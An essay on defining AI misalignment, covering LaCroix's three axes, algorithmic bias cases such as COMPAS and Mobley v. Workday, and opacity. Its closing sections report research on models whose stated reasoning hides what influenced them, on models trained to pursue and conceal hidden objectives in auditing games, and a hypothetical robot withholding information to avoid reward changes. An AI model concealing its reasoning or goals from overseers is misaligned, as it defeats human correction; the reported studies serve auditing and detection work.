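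If the department divides patrols in proportion to predicted crime, North gets six again, and the same false difference appears every month. If it instead moves one extra patrol each month to the district that looks worse, the arrests become 70 and 30, then 80 and 20. Collecting more data doesn't help in either case, because the software's earlier predictions determine where the police collect it.

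LaCroix is referring to the growing gap. He describes a loop in which heavily policed areas have more arrests and so attract more police, and quotes the scholar Ruha Benjamin, who calls predictive policing a "crime production algorithm". He offers no measurements of his own, so his example shows how such a system can go wrong, but not how often.

A resident of North may well suspect that something is wrong. But she can't inspect the software, she has no figures to show that South has just as much crime, and nobody asked her whether arrests were a sensible thing to count. The police and the developers are better placed to correct the error, but they have little reason to look for one because the arrest figures seem to confirm the predictions. LaCroix argues that the people most affected by the system are the least able to correct it. They are principals in theory, but in practice the police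 department's view prevails.

He therefore treats alignment as mainly a question of governance. Regulators and liability law can influence which objectives companies pursue, audits and reporting duties can spread information, and public consultation can change whose interests count. Someone who wants to help the residents of North has to find out which of these measures they lack, and they may lack all of them.

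### How separate are the axes?

LaCroix calls the axes orthogonal, meaning that less misalignment on one does not guarantee less on the others. In the policing case, for example, if the department replaced arrest records with a good survey of crime victims, its predictions would improve, but residents still could not check or challenge them. If it published the software and the data, residents could see what was wrong but could not correct it. If it gave residents a vote on its priorities, it would still lack accurate data on where crimes happen.

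LaCroix sums up his claim about the axes as "analytical separability, not empirical independence". They can be analyzed separately, but in practice they affect one another, and progress on one can set back another. A more accurate objective may require a larger dataset or a more complicated model that people will find harder to understand. Consulting more groups may make it harder to write down an objective at all.

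The axes are less distinct than they sound, even as analytical categories. LaCroix first describes the biased arrest records as a proxy problem on the objectives axis. Later in the same paper, he puts biased data collection on the information axis and says that it distorts the objective. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the department is counting the wrong thing and also doesn't know how much crime it is missing. But the same fact then appears on two axes, and counting crimes properly would improve both.

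LaCroix also places failures on the information axis when they occur in conditions unlike the system's training data. The tank classifier that sorted photographs by brightness failed in this way. Its builders trusted it because they didn't know what it had learned. Missing information can explain why a fault persists, but it isn't necessarily the fault itself. Even if the builders had known, the classifier would have detected tanks poorly until they retrained it.

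The principals axis also differs in kind from the other two. Condition (a) compares the objective function with what the principals really want, so nobody can say how wrong an objective is without first specifying whose wishes are the standard. It might be better to treat choosing a principal as a step before any measurement. One can ask how well the credit model serves the bank and how much the bank knows about it, ask the same about the applicants, and then compare. This approach shows where their interests conflict and loses little of the account's practical value.

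### Nyrup's objections

Rune Nyrup, a philosopher of science at Aarhus University, reviewed the book favourably in *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (2026) but thinks its definition covers too much. He fully accepts the objectives axis and likes that it replaces loose talk about values and goals with a definite class of problems that affects both existing and future technology. He notes, however, that the official wording mentions only the objective function, while LaCroix finds misleading proxies at many other stages of development in his own chapters. Because arrest records are training data, a strict reader of condition (a) might conclude that it doesn't cover bias in predictive policing.

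Nyrup is less convinced by the comparison with economics on the information axis. He agrees that people run into trouble when they know too little about whatever they delegate a task to. But in the usual principal-agent problem, the agent knows more than the principal about its own behaviour and abilities, as a mechanic knows which part he fitted. A credit model need not have any information about itself, and may be unable to use such information as a person would. Nyrup thinks relying on the comparison risks making AI systems seem more human than they are.

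LaCroix does not seem to have published a reply, but his papers suggest some. His 2026 account of moral hazard includes systems whose internal operations people can't observe, and this does not require the system to know anything. He also stresses that the missing knowledge often belongs to other people. For example, the company that sold the bank its model may know that the training data include hardly anyone from the district. This is a good answer, but it puts the difference in knowledge between two groups of people, while condition (b) puts it between a person and an AI system.

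Applying the economists' remedies to algorithms is harder to defend. Making an insured driver pay part of each loss encourages careful driving because he knows how he is driving and would rather keep his money. A credit model has no such knowledge or preference. LaCroix did say in 2022 that problems with the same structure may need different solutions, but if the solutions don't carry over, the comparison is less useful than the economic vocabulary suggests.

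The principal-agent account may fit some AI systems better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a robot that predicts its designers may rewrite its reward function, and withholds information from them to keep the function it has. That robot would be much like the mechanic. Nyrup says only that AI systems do not *necessarily* have private knowledge of themselves, so his objection allows for such a case. His objection is strongest against simple models like the bank's.

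Nyrup's other objection concerns the principals axis. He thinks some of LaCroix's cases fit it well, such as privacy on online platforms, where users and owners both delegate tasks to the same system and it serves the owners far better. But he rejects extending it to people who have no dealings with the system, and gives the example of a child who dies in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips. Her death is a grave injustice, but Nyrup doubts that calling it a problem of task delegation helps us understand it. She was not involved in any delegation, and that may be a central part of the injustice.

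LaCroix could reply that she counts as a stakeholder, since his definition includes people only indirectly affected by a system's creation. He could add that the principals axis is partly meant to show who has been left out. In 2026 he wanted people to ask of any system "whose interests determine whether it should exist at all". But the first reply only restates the definition, and the second doesn't explain what delegation to an AI system has to do with her death, which would have been just as unjust if the same minerals had gone into washing machines.

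The applicants whom the bank refuses and the residents of North did not delegate anything either, but they suffer because of how a system performs a task that somebody gave it. The bank refuses applicants because of the model's score, and patrols go to North because of the software's prediction. If the account counted harms that come from performing the task but not harms that come from producing the equipment, it would include biased decisions and exclude the mine and most of the environmental damage. LaCroix made a somewhat similar distinction in 2022, when he counted any problem internal to a model as an alignment problem and said only that harmful consequences outside it "might also" be called one.

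Nyrup suggests keeping the name "alignment problem" for the objectives axis and treating it as one part of a wider class of problems about delegating tasks to AI. He thinks LaCroix has found something important in that wider class, but that calling all of it the alignment problem stretches the term too far from its ordinary use. He admits that this may be a quibble about words, but thinks it should matter to LaCroix, who dislikes imprecise language.

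In Nyrup's terms, opacity would be a delegation problem, not an alignment problem. A biased model would be misaligned if the bank wanted equal treatment but not if it wanted to exclude the district, much as under Korinek and Balwit's direct alignment. In the second case, the injustice would be a conflict between the bank and the applicants. LaCroix could object that this lets the bank call its model aligned. Nyrup could answer that the bank would still have to defend what it used the model to do.

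## When is algorithmic bias a failure to align a system?

Nyrup would call a biased model misaligned only if its objective departs from what people wanted of it. Calling a model misaligned in this sense is a claim about what caused its bias. If a mismatch between the objective and the aim produced the bias, correcting the mismatch should remove much of it. This explanation fits a health-care algorithm that predicted the wrong quantity, but it fits poorly where two reasonable standards of fairness conflict. It doesn't apply where the operator wanted the bias or didn't mind it, because there is no mismatch to correct.

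### Cost in place of need

Many US hospitals offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complex health needs. The help is expensive, so these hospitals use commercial software to choose who gets it. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used program. They had access to the algorithm's inputs, objective and scores, and to the patients' later medical records, which outside researchers rarely get.

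The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone whose risk score was above the 97th percentile for extra care, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, 26.3% more than the White average of 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with equal scores.

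The problem came from the algorithm's prediction target, each patient's medical costs over the coming year. Race was not an input. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients had average costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients' costs were about $1,801 a year lower than those of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. A patient who needed care and didn't get it could therefore receive the same score as a patient who didn't need it.

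To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new models on the hospital's data, again excluding race, and varied only the quantity each model predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the model that predicted total cost and 26.7% in the model that predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

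The 26.7% is probably a better guide than the 46.5% to what a hospital could achieve by changing the target, because the simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded during the year the algorithm was trying to predict. No hospital has those records when it must choose patients.

Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could be chance. Picking those with the most predicted illness within each band would have given 26.9%. Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020), in *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, describe almost the reverse problem in a child welfare office, where caseworkers overrode a model's risk estimates more often than was justified, although the model was more accurate than the previous practice. They treat fairness as one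 of the values a system should meet, and argue for aligning the whole chain of decisions, including the people in it. For the hospital, that would mean testing who gets the nurses as well as who gets high scores.

The researchers took their results to the algorithm's manufacturer. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of cost and health. This cut the bias by 86% on one measure, though Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports 84%. How many patients got more care as a result is less clear. The study did not name the algorithm, and eight of the top US health insurers declined to comment on it for Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

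This is a very strong case of misalignment explaining a bias, because the researchers kept the data and training method, changed the objective, and much of the disparity went away. It also meets Großmann's requirement to judge alignment against a target set beforehand, since the algorithm's stated goal was already to predict complex health needs.

The target wasn't perfectly clear, though. Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable choice, because part of the programme's purpose was to save money. The algorithm served a hospital well if the hospital cared only about predicting expense. But a hospital that wanted to save money would have done better to predict avoidable costs than all costs, since these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies and increase some other spending, such as primary care.

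The wrong objective only partly explains the bias. If hospitals spent the same on equally sick Black and White patients, ranking people by cost would still be a crude way to find the sickest, but it wouldn't systematically put Black patients lower. The algorithm was biased because its error followed an existing inequality in spending. A better objective can stop an algorithm from passing that inequality on, but it won't improve anyone's access to care.

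### Two standards that cannot both hold

COMPAS is a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending, and some US courts use it when deciding whom to release. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica, examined its scores in Broward County, Florida. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as White ones. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high score meant the same thing for both groups, because similar proportions of Black and White defendants with high scores reoffended.

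Both claims can be true of the same tool. To see why, we need four quantities for each group:

- **Base rate (p):** the share of the group who reoffend.
- **Positive predictive value (PPV):** of the people the tool flags as high risk, the share who reoffend.
- **False-negative rate (FNR):** of the people who reoffend, the share the tool fails to flag.
- **False-positive rate (FPR):** of the people who do not reoffend, the share the tool flags anyway.

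Northpointe was defending equal PPV, and ProPublica was complaining about unequal FPR. Now take a group of N people. Of these, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For every person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Multiplying gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

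Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but half of group A reoffends and only a fifth of group B does.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 500 | 200 |
| People it flags who do not reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| Everyone who does not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
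| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

In both groups, four out of five people the tool flags go on to reoffend, and the tool flags the same share of reoffenders in each. But it is four times as likely to flag someone who would not reoffend if that person is in group A rather than group B.

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, set out this relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) and applied it to COMPAS. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan had reached a similar result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) for tools that give each person a probability instead of a flag. They considered three conditions. The scores should be calibrated, so that in each group 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 reoffend. People who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not.

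A short calculation shows why these conditions conflict. In a group with base rate p, reoffenders have an average score of y and everyone else has an average score of x. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate, so py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If two groups have the same x and y but different base rates, the equation can hold for both only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means the tool predicts perfectly. Without perfect prediction, all three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal.

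Researchers usually count a new arrest as reoffending, but arrests depend partly on where the police look. A perfect record of crimes might show that the two groups offend at the same rate, in which case this conflict would disappear. But if a perfect record still showed any difference in base rates, the conflict would remain. More accurate predictions would narrow the gap between the groups' false-positive rates but not close it. With a PPV of 0.9 in the example, the rates fall to about 9% and 2%, but the first is still four times the second.

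The court could insist on a false-positive rate of 5% in both groups, but another measure would have to change. If a flag must still be right 80% of the time, the tool can catch only 100 of group A's 500 reoffenders. If it must still catch 400 of them, it can flag only 25 people in group A who would not reoffend, so a flag would be right 94% of the time in group A and 80% of the time in group B. The tool would then have to be better at distinguishing reoffenders from others in group A, and there may be nobody who knows how to improve it that way.

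A judge may reasonably want a flag to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant who isn't going to reoffend may reasonably care more about his chance of being jailed needlessly. Both objectives are properly stated, so calling the tool misaligned doesn't tell the court what to change. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list the paper by Kleinberg and his co-authors among attempts to align algorithmic decisions with complex human goals, but its main result is that some of those goals cannot be met together.

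Somebody therefore has to choose a criterion, and the choice should depend on what the score is for. A defendant may lose his freedom because of a false positive, but in the hospital a high score brings extra care, so the patients most at risk are those whose scores are too low. Obermeyer and colleagues also noted that the fairness conditions cannot all hold at once. They compared illness at equal scores because the hospital was using the scores to decide who got help. Their finding of bias therefore also depends on a choice of criterion, though that choice is easy to defend.

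If nobody chooses a fairness criterion, training may in effect determine which one the system meets. The hospital's algorithm, for example, was roughly calibrated for cost across the two groups even though race was not an input. Once a court or hospital has adopted a criterion, misalignment becomes a useful idea again, because engineers can check whether the tool meets it.

### Bias that suits the operator

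In 2022, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup, alleging that it had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company denied wrongdoing and settled the following year for $365,000. If the allegation was right, the software did what its operator wanted, and its bias was a failure of alignment only by someone else's standard.

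An older dispute over pensions shows that this can happen without ill will. In *Spirt*, a 1982 federal appeals case, a retirement benefits administrator used mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. Women live longer on average, so the same savings have to last them longer. The tables were a good guide to what the administrator needed to know, and it need not have wished women any harm. The court still held it liable for sex discrimination. Four years earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled against a Los Angeles utility that made women pay more into their pensions, refusing to accept a true generalisation about women as a reason to treat each woman accordingly.

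A more faithful proxy reduced the bias in the hospital case, but the proxy in the pension case was already faithful enough, and its faithfulness produced the difference in payments.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known current lawsuit over hiring software may involve both a poor proxy and bias that suits employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants through Workday's human resources software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another rejection was for a job much like the one he was already doing for the same company as a contractor.

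Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers. Workday replied that it only sells software, so employment discrimination law doesn't apply to it. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case go ahead in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), on the theory that Workday may be the employers' agent. The relevant statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers gave it the traditional employer's task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. Lin contrasted this with an employer who uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by birthdate and filter out everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent, because a spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

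LaCroix uses "agent" for the AI system, but the agent in the lawsuit would be Workday itself, which can pay damages. At the hearing, Lin imagined a vendor that deliberately sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers. The tool would be aligned by Dung's definition, but not directly aligned if the employers did not want those applicants rejected, and neither classification determines whom the applicants can sue. Lin was concerned that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the law covered agents, since the employers did not know and the vendor was not the employer.

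Mobley's complaint also leaves open what kind of bias this would be. It alleges that Workday's tool "caters to the prejudicial preferences of the client-employer". A tool that learned those preferences accurately would serve the employers who held them. But the plaintiffs also object to "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, which Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) describes as part of their case about disability. If someone was out of work because of an illness but can now do the job, a tool that marks her down for the gap may be failing the employer as well as her.

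No court has yet decided whether the tools are biased. In June 2026, Lin allowed most of an amended complaint to proceed, including claims under California law, and in September the plaintiffs asked her to certify a class action that could cover millions of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November. It also asked her to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the case to claim age discrimination, as Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports. Workday says that the software considers only qualifications, that customers set it up differently and make their own hiring decisions, and that nobody has shown that its tools assessed most of the applications. Lin plans to hear arguments on the class action in March 2027.

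There have been few such lawsuits. According to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a translated Reuters report, experts think one reason may be that many applicants don't know employers are using AI.

### What discrimination law adds

US law separates two kinds of discrimination claim. In disparate treatment, the employer intends to treat a protected group worse. In disparate impact, a practice puts the group at a significant disadvantage, regardless of intent. Lin explained that a plaintiff claiming disparate impact must identify a specific practice and show that it causes a significant disparity. She let Mobley's disparate-impact claims continue but dismissed those that alleged intent. Even if Workday knew about discriminatory effects, that alone would not show that it meant to produce them.

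This distinction matters for the bank that rejects reliable applicants from one district. The model is directly aligned with the bank whether the bank wants the refusals or doesn't care about them, but a court might find intentional discrimination only in the first case. In that case, the hostile motive that makes the model a good match for the bank is also the strongest evidence against the bank. It would be strange if calling the model "aligned" suggested that the bank was less responsible.

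Disparate-impact law does involve something close to an alignment question, but only after the plaintiff has shown a disparate impact. In an ordinary race or sex case, the employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. A test that does not predict job performance is a bad proxy and fails this requirement. Even if the employer's defense succeeds, the plaintiff can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve the same purpose with less disparity. Changing the hospital algorithm's target from cost to illness is that sort of alternative, although employment law does not govern that case.

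So the law considers how well a practice serves the employer's aim, compares its effects on different groups, and establishes who is responsible for the result. In 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from disparate-impact enforcement. But private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims, as the law firm Duane Morris points out in discussing Mobley's case on its podcast, *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

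### Why is discrimination wrong?

A biased decision could still be wrong even if a legislature made it legal. Philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong, and some of their theories fit the idea of a mismatched objective better than others.

In *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because of the harm it does. This is the easiest theory to turn into an alignment target. The bank's refusals make people in the district worse off, so a model that took proper account of everyone's welfare would avoid them, at least where the harm outweighed the benefits. But suppose a company's software rejects a job applicant because she is Black, and that afternoon she gets a better job elsewhere. The rejection may have done her no lasting harm, and perhaps even some good, but many people would say the company still wronged her.

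Deborah Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that a distinction between people is wrongful if it demeans some of them, treating them as having lower moral worth. Whether it does so depends on history and social context, not simply on intent. A bank that refused loans to everyone whose surname began with A would be acting absurdly, but it probably wouldn't be demeaning anybody. Refusing everyone from a district where an ethnic minority lives might well be demeaning, even if both rules turned away equal numbers of reliable borrowers and cost the bank the same amount of business. An objective that counted only losses and mistaken refusals would score the two rules the same.

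Benjamin Eidelson, in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), explains part of the wrong of discrimination as a failure to treat people as individuals, which involves paying attention to how they have shaped their own lives. An applicant who has paid every bill on time for twenty years has given the bank good evidence about herself. If the model leaves this out and scores her by her neighbours, she has a complaint even if its predictions for the district are right on average. Using the mortality tables is less clearly wrong on this theory, since nobody chooses how long women tend to live. It isn't obviously wrong on Hellman's theory either, since paying a woman less each month because she will probably live longer does not seem to rank her beneath a man. The courts may have been enforcing a principle broader than either theory, or the practice may have been less wrong than its illegality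 suggests.

Someone who prefers a broad definition of alignment could add these requirements to the target. The bank's model would then have to avoid harming people unjustly, avoid demeaning them and take account of what they had done as individuals. There is nothing wrong with this, and engineers may need such a list. But calling the model "misaligned" would then mean that it had broken a rule against discrimination, and we would still need Hellman or Eidelson to explain why there should be such a rule. The target would also have to include more than people's interests, since the interests of the woman who found a better job may not have suffered.

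Discrimination law also has gaps, because it generally protects only particular groups, such as those defined by race, sex, age or disability. If the refused district is the new suburb where few people have borrowed, its residents may have no legal claim, and the bank's refusals probably don't demean them. But if the bank meant to lend to reliable people wherever they live, its model still leads it to reject good customers. The wrong objective may be the main problem in this case, and the bank has its own reasons to correct it.

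## Is opacity itself a misalignment, or does it only hide one?

The bank can correct its objective only if it notices that its model is turning away good customers, and it may never notice if nobody can follow how the model works. LaCroix counts missing information as a source of misalignment in its own right, while Nyrup doubts that it belongs under the alignment problem. The question is difficult partly because "opacity" covers several conditions with different causes and remedies.

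### Burrell's three forms of opacity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity in 2016, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) lists as intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch. The bank's applicants face the first if the bank keeps its model secret, loan officers who don't know statistics face the second, and the engineers face the third. The model stays opaque to the engineers despite their training and full access, because people reason in a few steps with concepts they can name, and the model doesn't.

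When a tool is opaque because its maker keeps it secret, the remedy is disclosure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not check COMPAS's method because it was a trade secret. The court let judges keep using the tool, but it required written warnings about the tool's limits and forbade judges to make the score the deciding factor. Rost thinks anyone with statistical training could assess COMPAS if its maker disclosed how it works.

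A defendant who knows no statistics would learn little from the published formula. He needs education or, more realistically, a lawyer who can hire an expert. Neither disclosure nor education would make a large neural network intelligible, so addressing cognitive mismatch requires interpretability research.

*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* suggests that systems able to explain their decisions could help with both illiteracy and mismatch. But according to the 2018 paper, secrecy may be hard to remove and is sometimes worth keeping. For instance, a bank that published its fraud checks in full would help fraudsters.

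### Does missing information cause misalignment?

LaCroix writes that a system with a perfectly specified objective may still fail to be aligned because nobody can effectively monitor or verify its outputs. He could mean that missing information leads to misalignment. Suppose the bank's model assesses salaried city workers accurately, and the bank starts using it for farmers, who earn most of their money at harvest. The model counts the lean months against them and rejects reliable farmers. Anyone who understood how it handled irregular income would have predicted this. Opacity helped cause the wrong refusals and will probably delay their correction.

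He could also be making the stronger claim that a system nobody can verify is misaligned for that reason alone. Some of his wording suggests this, although in his official definition he says only that a problem *can* arise.

The rival position is that opacity only hides misalignment. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* comes close to this when it separates alignment from the "assurance problem" of telling whether a system is aligned. Someone who holds this view can accept nearly everything in the farmers' story. She should probably concede that opacity does more than hide misalignment, since it led the bank to use the model where it would fail. But she can still say that the misalignment is the refusal of reliable farmers, and that opacity is one of its causes.

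LaCroix's guessing game shows that ignorance can defeat a shared aim, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that a person's ignorance of a system makes the system misaligned. In the game, the agent fails because it doesn't know which number the principal picked, whereas with opacity the principal doesn't know enough about the agent.

### Four credit models

A fairer test of the stronger claim is to keep a model's decisions the same and change only how well people understand it.

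A bank could score loan applicants with a published formula that adds up points for income, savings and past defaults, and that treats equally reliable applicants alike. People understand this model and it behaves well, so nobody in this debate objects to it.

Suppose that another bank uses a huge neural network that nobody can understand, and that the network always gives applicants the same decision the formula would have given. The stronger claim, that opacity is itself misalignment, implies that the network is less aligned than the formula even though their decisions are identical. It also implies that if an engineer proved the two equivalent, the network would become better aligned without any change to its weights.

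That is an odd thing to say about the network, but less odd to say about the whole lending operation, because the bank's staff can now answer questions and catch mistakes. Jha and colleagues' advice to specify what is supposed to be aligned is useful here, because opacity can be a defect in how a bank lends without being a defect in its model.

LaCroix could reply that the example assumes an opaque model will go on behaving well, which nobody could know, and that people reasonably want more than luck. One might agree but answer that this is a criticism of the bank for relying on the model, not of the model itself. A driver who shuts her eyes on an empty road is reckless even if she hits nobody and nothing is wrong with her car.

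A model can also be biased when people understand it. Suppose the bank's published formula takes off twenty points for living in one district. Everyone can see the deduction, but reliable residents still can't get loans. Publishing the formula does help them challenge it, because it makes the practice behind a disparate impact much easier to identify.

The remaining case is a model that is both opaque and biased, and such models exist. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. Their software proposed features that might affect a decision, wrote two versions of each application that differed in one feature, and compared the model's decisions. It reported a feature if the effect was statistically significant and the model gave that feature as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases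 where the decision changed.

Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, reached different decisions on two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In its written reasoning, the model treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern in one application and as outweighed by good credit in the other. It did not give religion as a reason in either. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often.

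Arcuschin and colleagues call any systematic effect of this kind a bias, whether or not it is unfair. A lender would struggle to justify a preference based on religion, but the software also found that one model preferred job candidates with better Spanish, which might be sensible for some jobs.

Researchers discovered all this without looking inside any of the models. Even when a network is too complex for anyone to follow, a researcher may still be able to detect its bias by sending it thousands of applications. An applicant, who sees only one letter, is much less able to detect it. How much opacity hides therefore depends on what people can do besides look inside the model.

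The two positions disagree only about opaque models that behave well. For these models, the view that opacity only hides misalignment seems right if we are judging the model itself. But some people think a model should be understandable whatever decisions it produces.

### Are people owed an explanation anyway?

Suppose a woman applies for a mortgage she can't afford, and the bank correctly refuses her without giving a reason. She can't tell whether the bank confused her with someone with the same name. She also doesn't know whether to pay off her credit card or wait for a pay rise before she applies again. She may have a fair complaint even though the decision was right.

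Rost draws two requirements from political theory that could explain her complaint. Legitimacy requires people in authority to justify their decisions with reasons accessible to those the decisions bind. Non-domination requires that affected people have a practical ability to challenge and review decisions. A bank could violate both without making any mistakes. Rost applies them to governments and other governing arrangements, so applying them to a private lender needs a further argument. That argument is stronger if most lenders use the same model and she has nowhere else to borrow.

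The law already recognises something like this claim. In the US, people who are refused credit are entitled to the specific reasons. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on an Austrian case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result might be.

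The bank could give that sort of explanation even for a network nobody understands, by running the woman's application again with a higher income or a smaller debt. So cognitive mismatch need not stop a bank from telling applicants something useful, and secrecy or indifference may be the bigger obstacle.

Explanations also matter to people seeking compensation. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) points out that victims of a faulty system may have to prove what caused their loss, which opacity makes difficult. It warns that after-the-fact explanations of a black-box model may not be good enough to prove causation.

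An absolute right to explanation could leave some people worse off, though. If an opaque model would approve fifty reliable people whom the simple formula refuses, those fifty would probably rather have the loan. A reader might also fairly say that nobody seems to owe me an explanation when a filter puts an advertisement in my junk folder. The claim is most convincing where the stakes are high and the person has no other way to find an error.

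Someone who accepts that people are owed explanations can add them to the standard for alignment. The opaque network then falls short, which means we called it well-behaved too quickly, having looked only at its decisions. It would be failing to give people the explanations they are owed, but that wouldn't be a sign that it has the wrong objective.

### When a model gives its own reasons

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to offer an easy way to explain their decisions. This text, called a chain of thought, is a good explanation only if it is faithful, meaning that it mentions what influenced the answer.

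In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave early evidence that models' stated reasoning often omits what influenced their answers. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their reasoning. They also found that models would justify stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype.

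*Walk the Talk?* (2025) reports a similar result. In one question, models had to say whether a man or a woman was "acting calmly and reasonably", and the correct answer was that nobody could tell. A Claude model chose the man with a probability of 26%, in line with a stereotype, while GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, leaned toward the woman. Neither model's explanations mentioned gender as an influence.

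In 2025, Chen and colleagues inserted hints into multiple-choice questions for two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation may still be unfaithful.

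Young ran the same kind of test on twelve open-weight models. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training method predicted them better than its size did. Classifying the same cases in three different ways changed the rates by up to 12.9 percentage points.

In Young's keyword-based count, the models acknowledged the hints in about 87.5% of their working but in only 28.6% of their final answers. A company that shows users only the final answer may therefore hide most of the evidence from them.

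These percentages cover only cases where researchers planted a hint and the hint worked, so they don't show that the rest of a model's reasoning was false. Young also cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought can leave things out and still help people spot dangerous behaviour. An incomplete chain of thought may be enough for an engineer watching thousands of conversations for signs of trouble, but it isn't enough for the woman who wants to know why the bank refused her.

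### Searching for a planted objective

If a model's own account is unreliable, perhaps people should look at its internal workings instead. Researchers can test whether that helps by planting a fault in a model and seeing who discovers it, a kind of experiment that *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls an auditing game.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a well-known auditing experiment in 2025. They trained a language model to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, even when those scores were mistaken, and to conceal this. For example, it would put chocolate in recipes where chocolate didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send it prompts and read the replies, and did not find it.

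This is encouraging, but four teams is a small sample. The successful teams could search the training data as well as the network, so their success shows that access helped but not how much interpretability contributed.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison using 56 models, each given one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained not to confess it. A language model acting as an automated investigator questioned each one and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model, by writing many varied pieces of text for it to continue.

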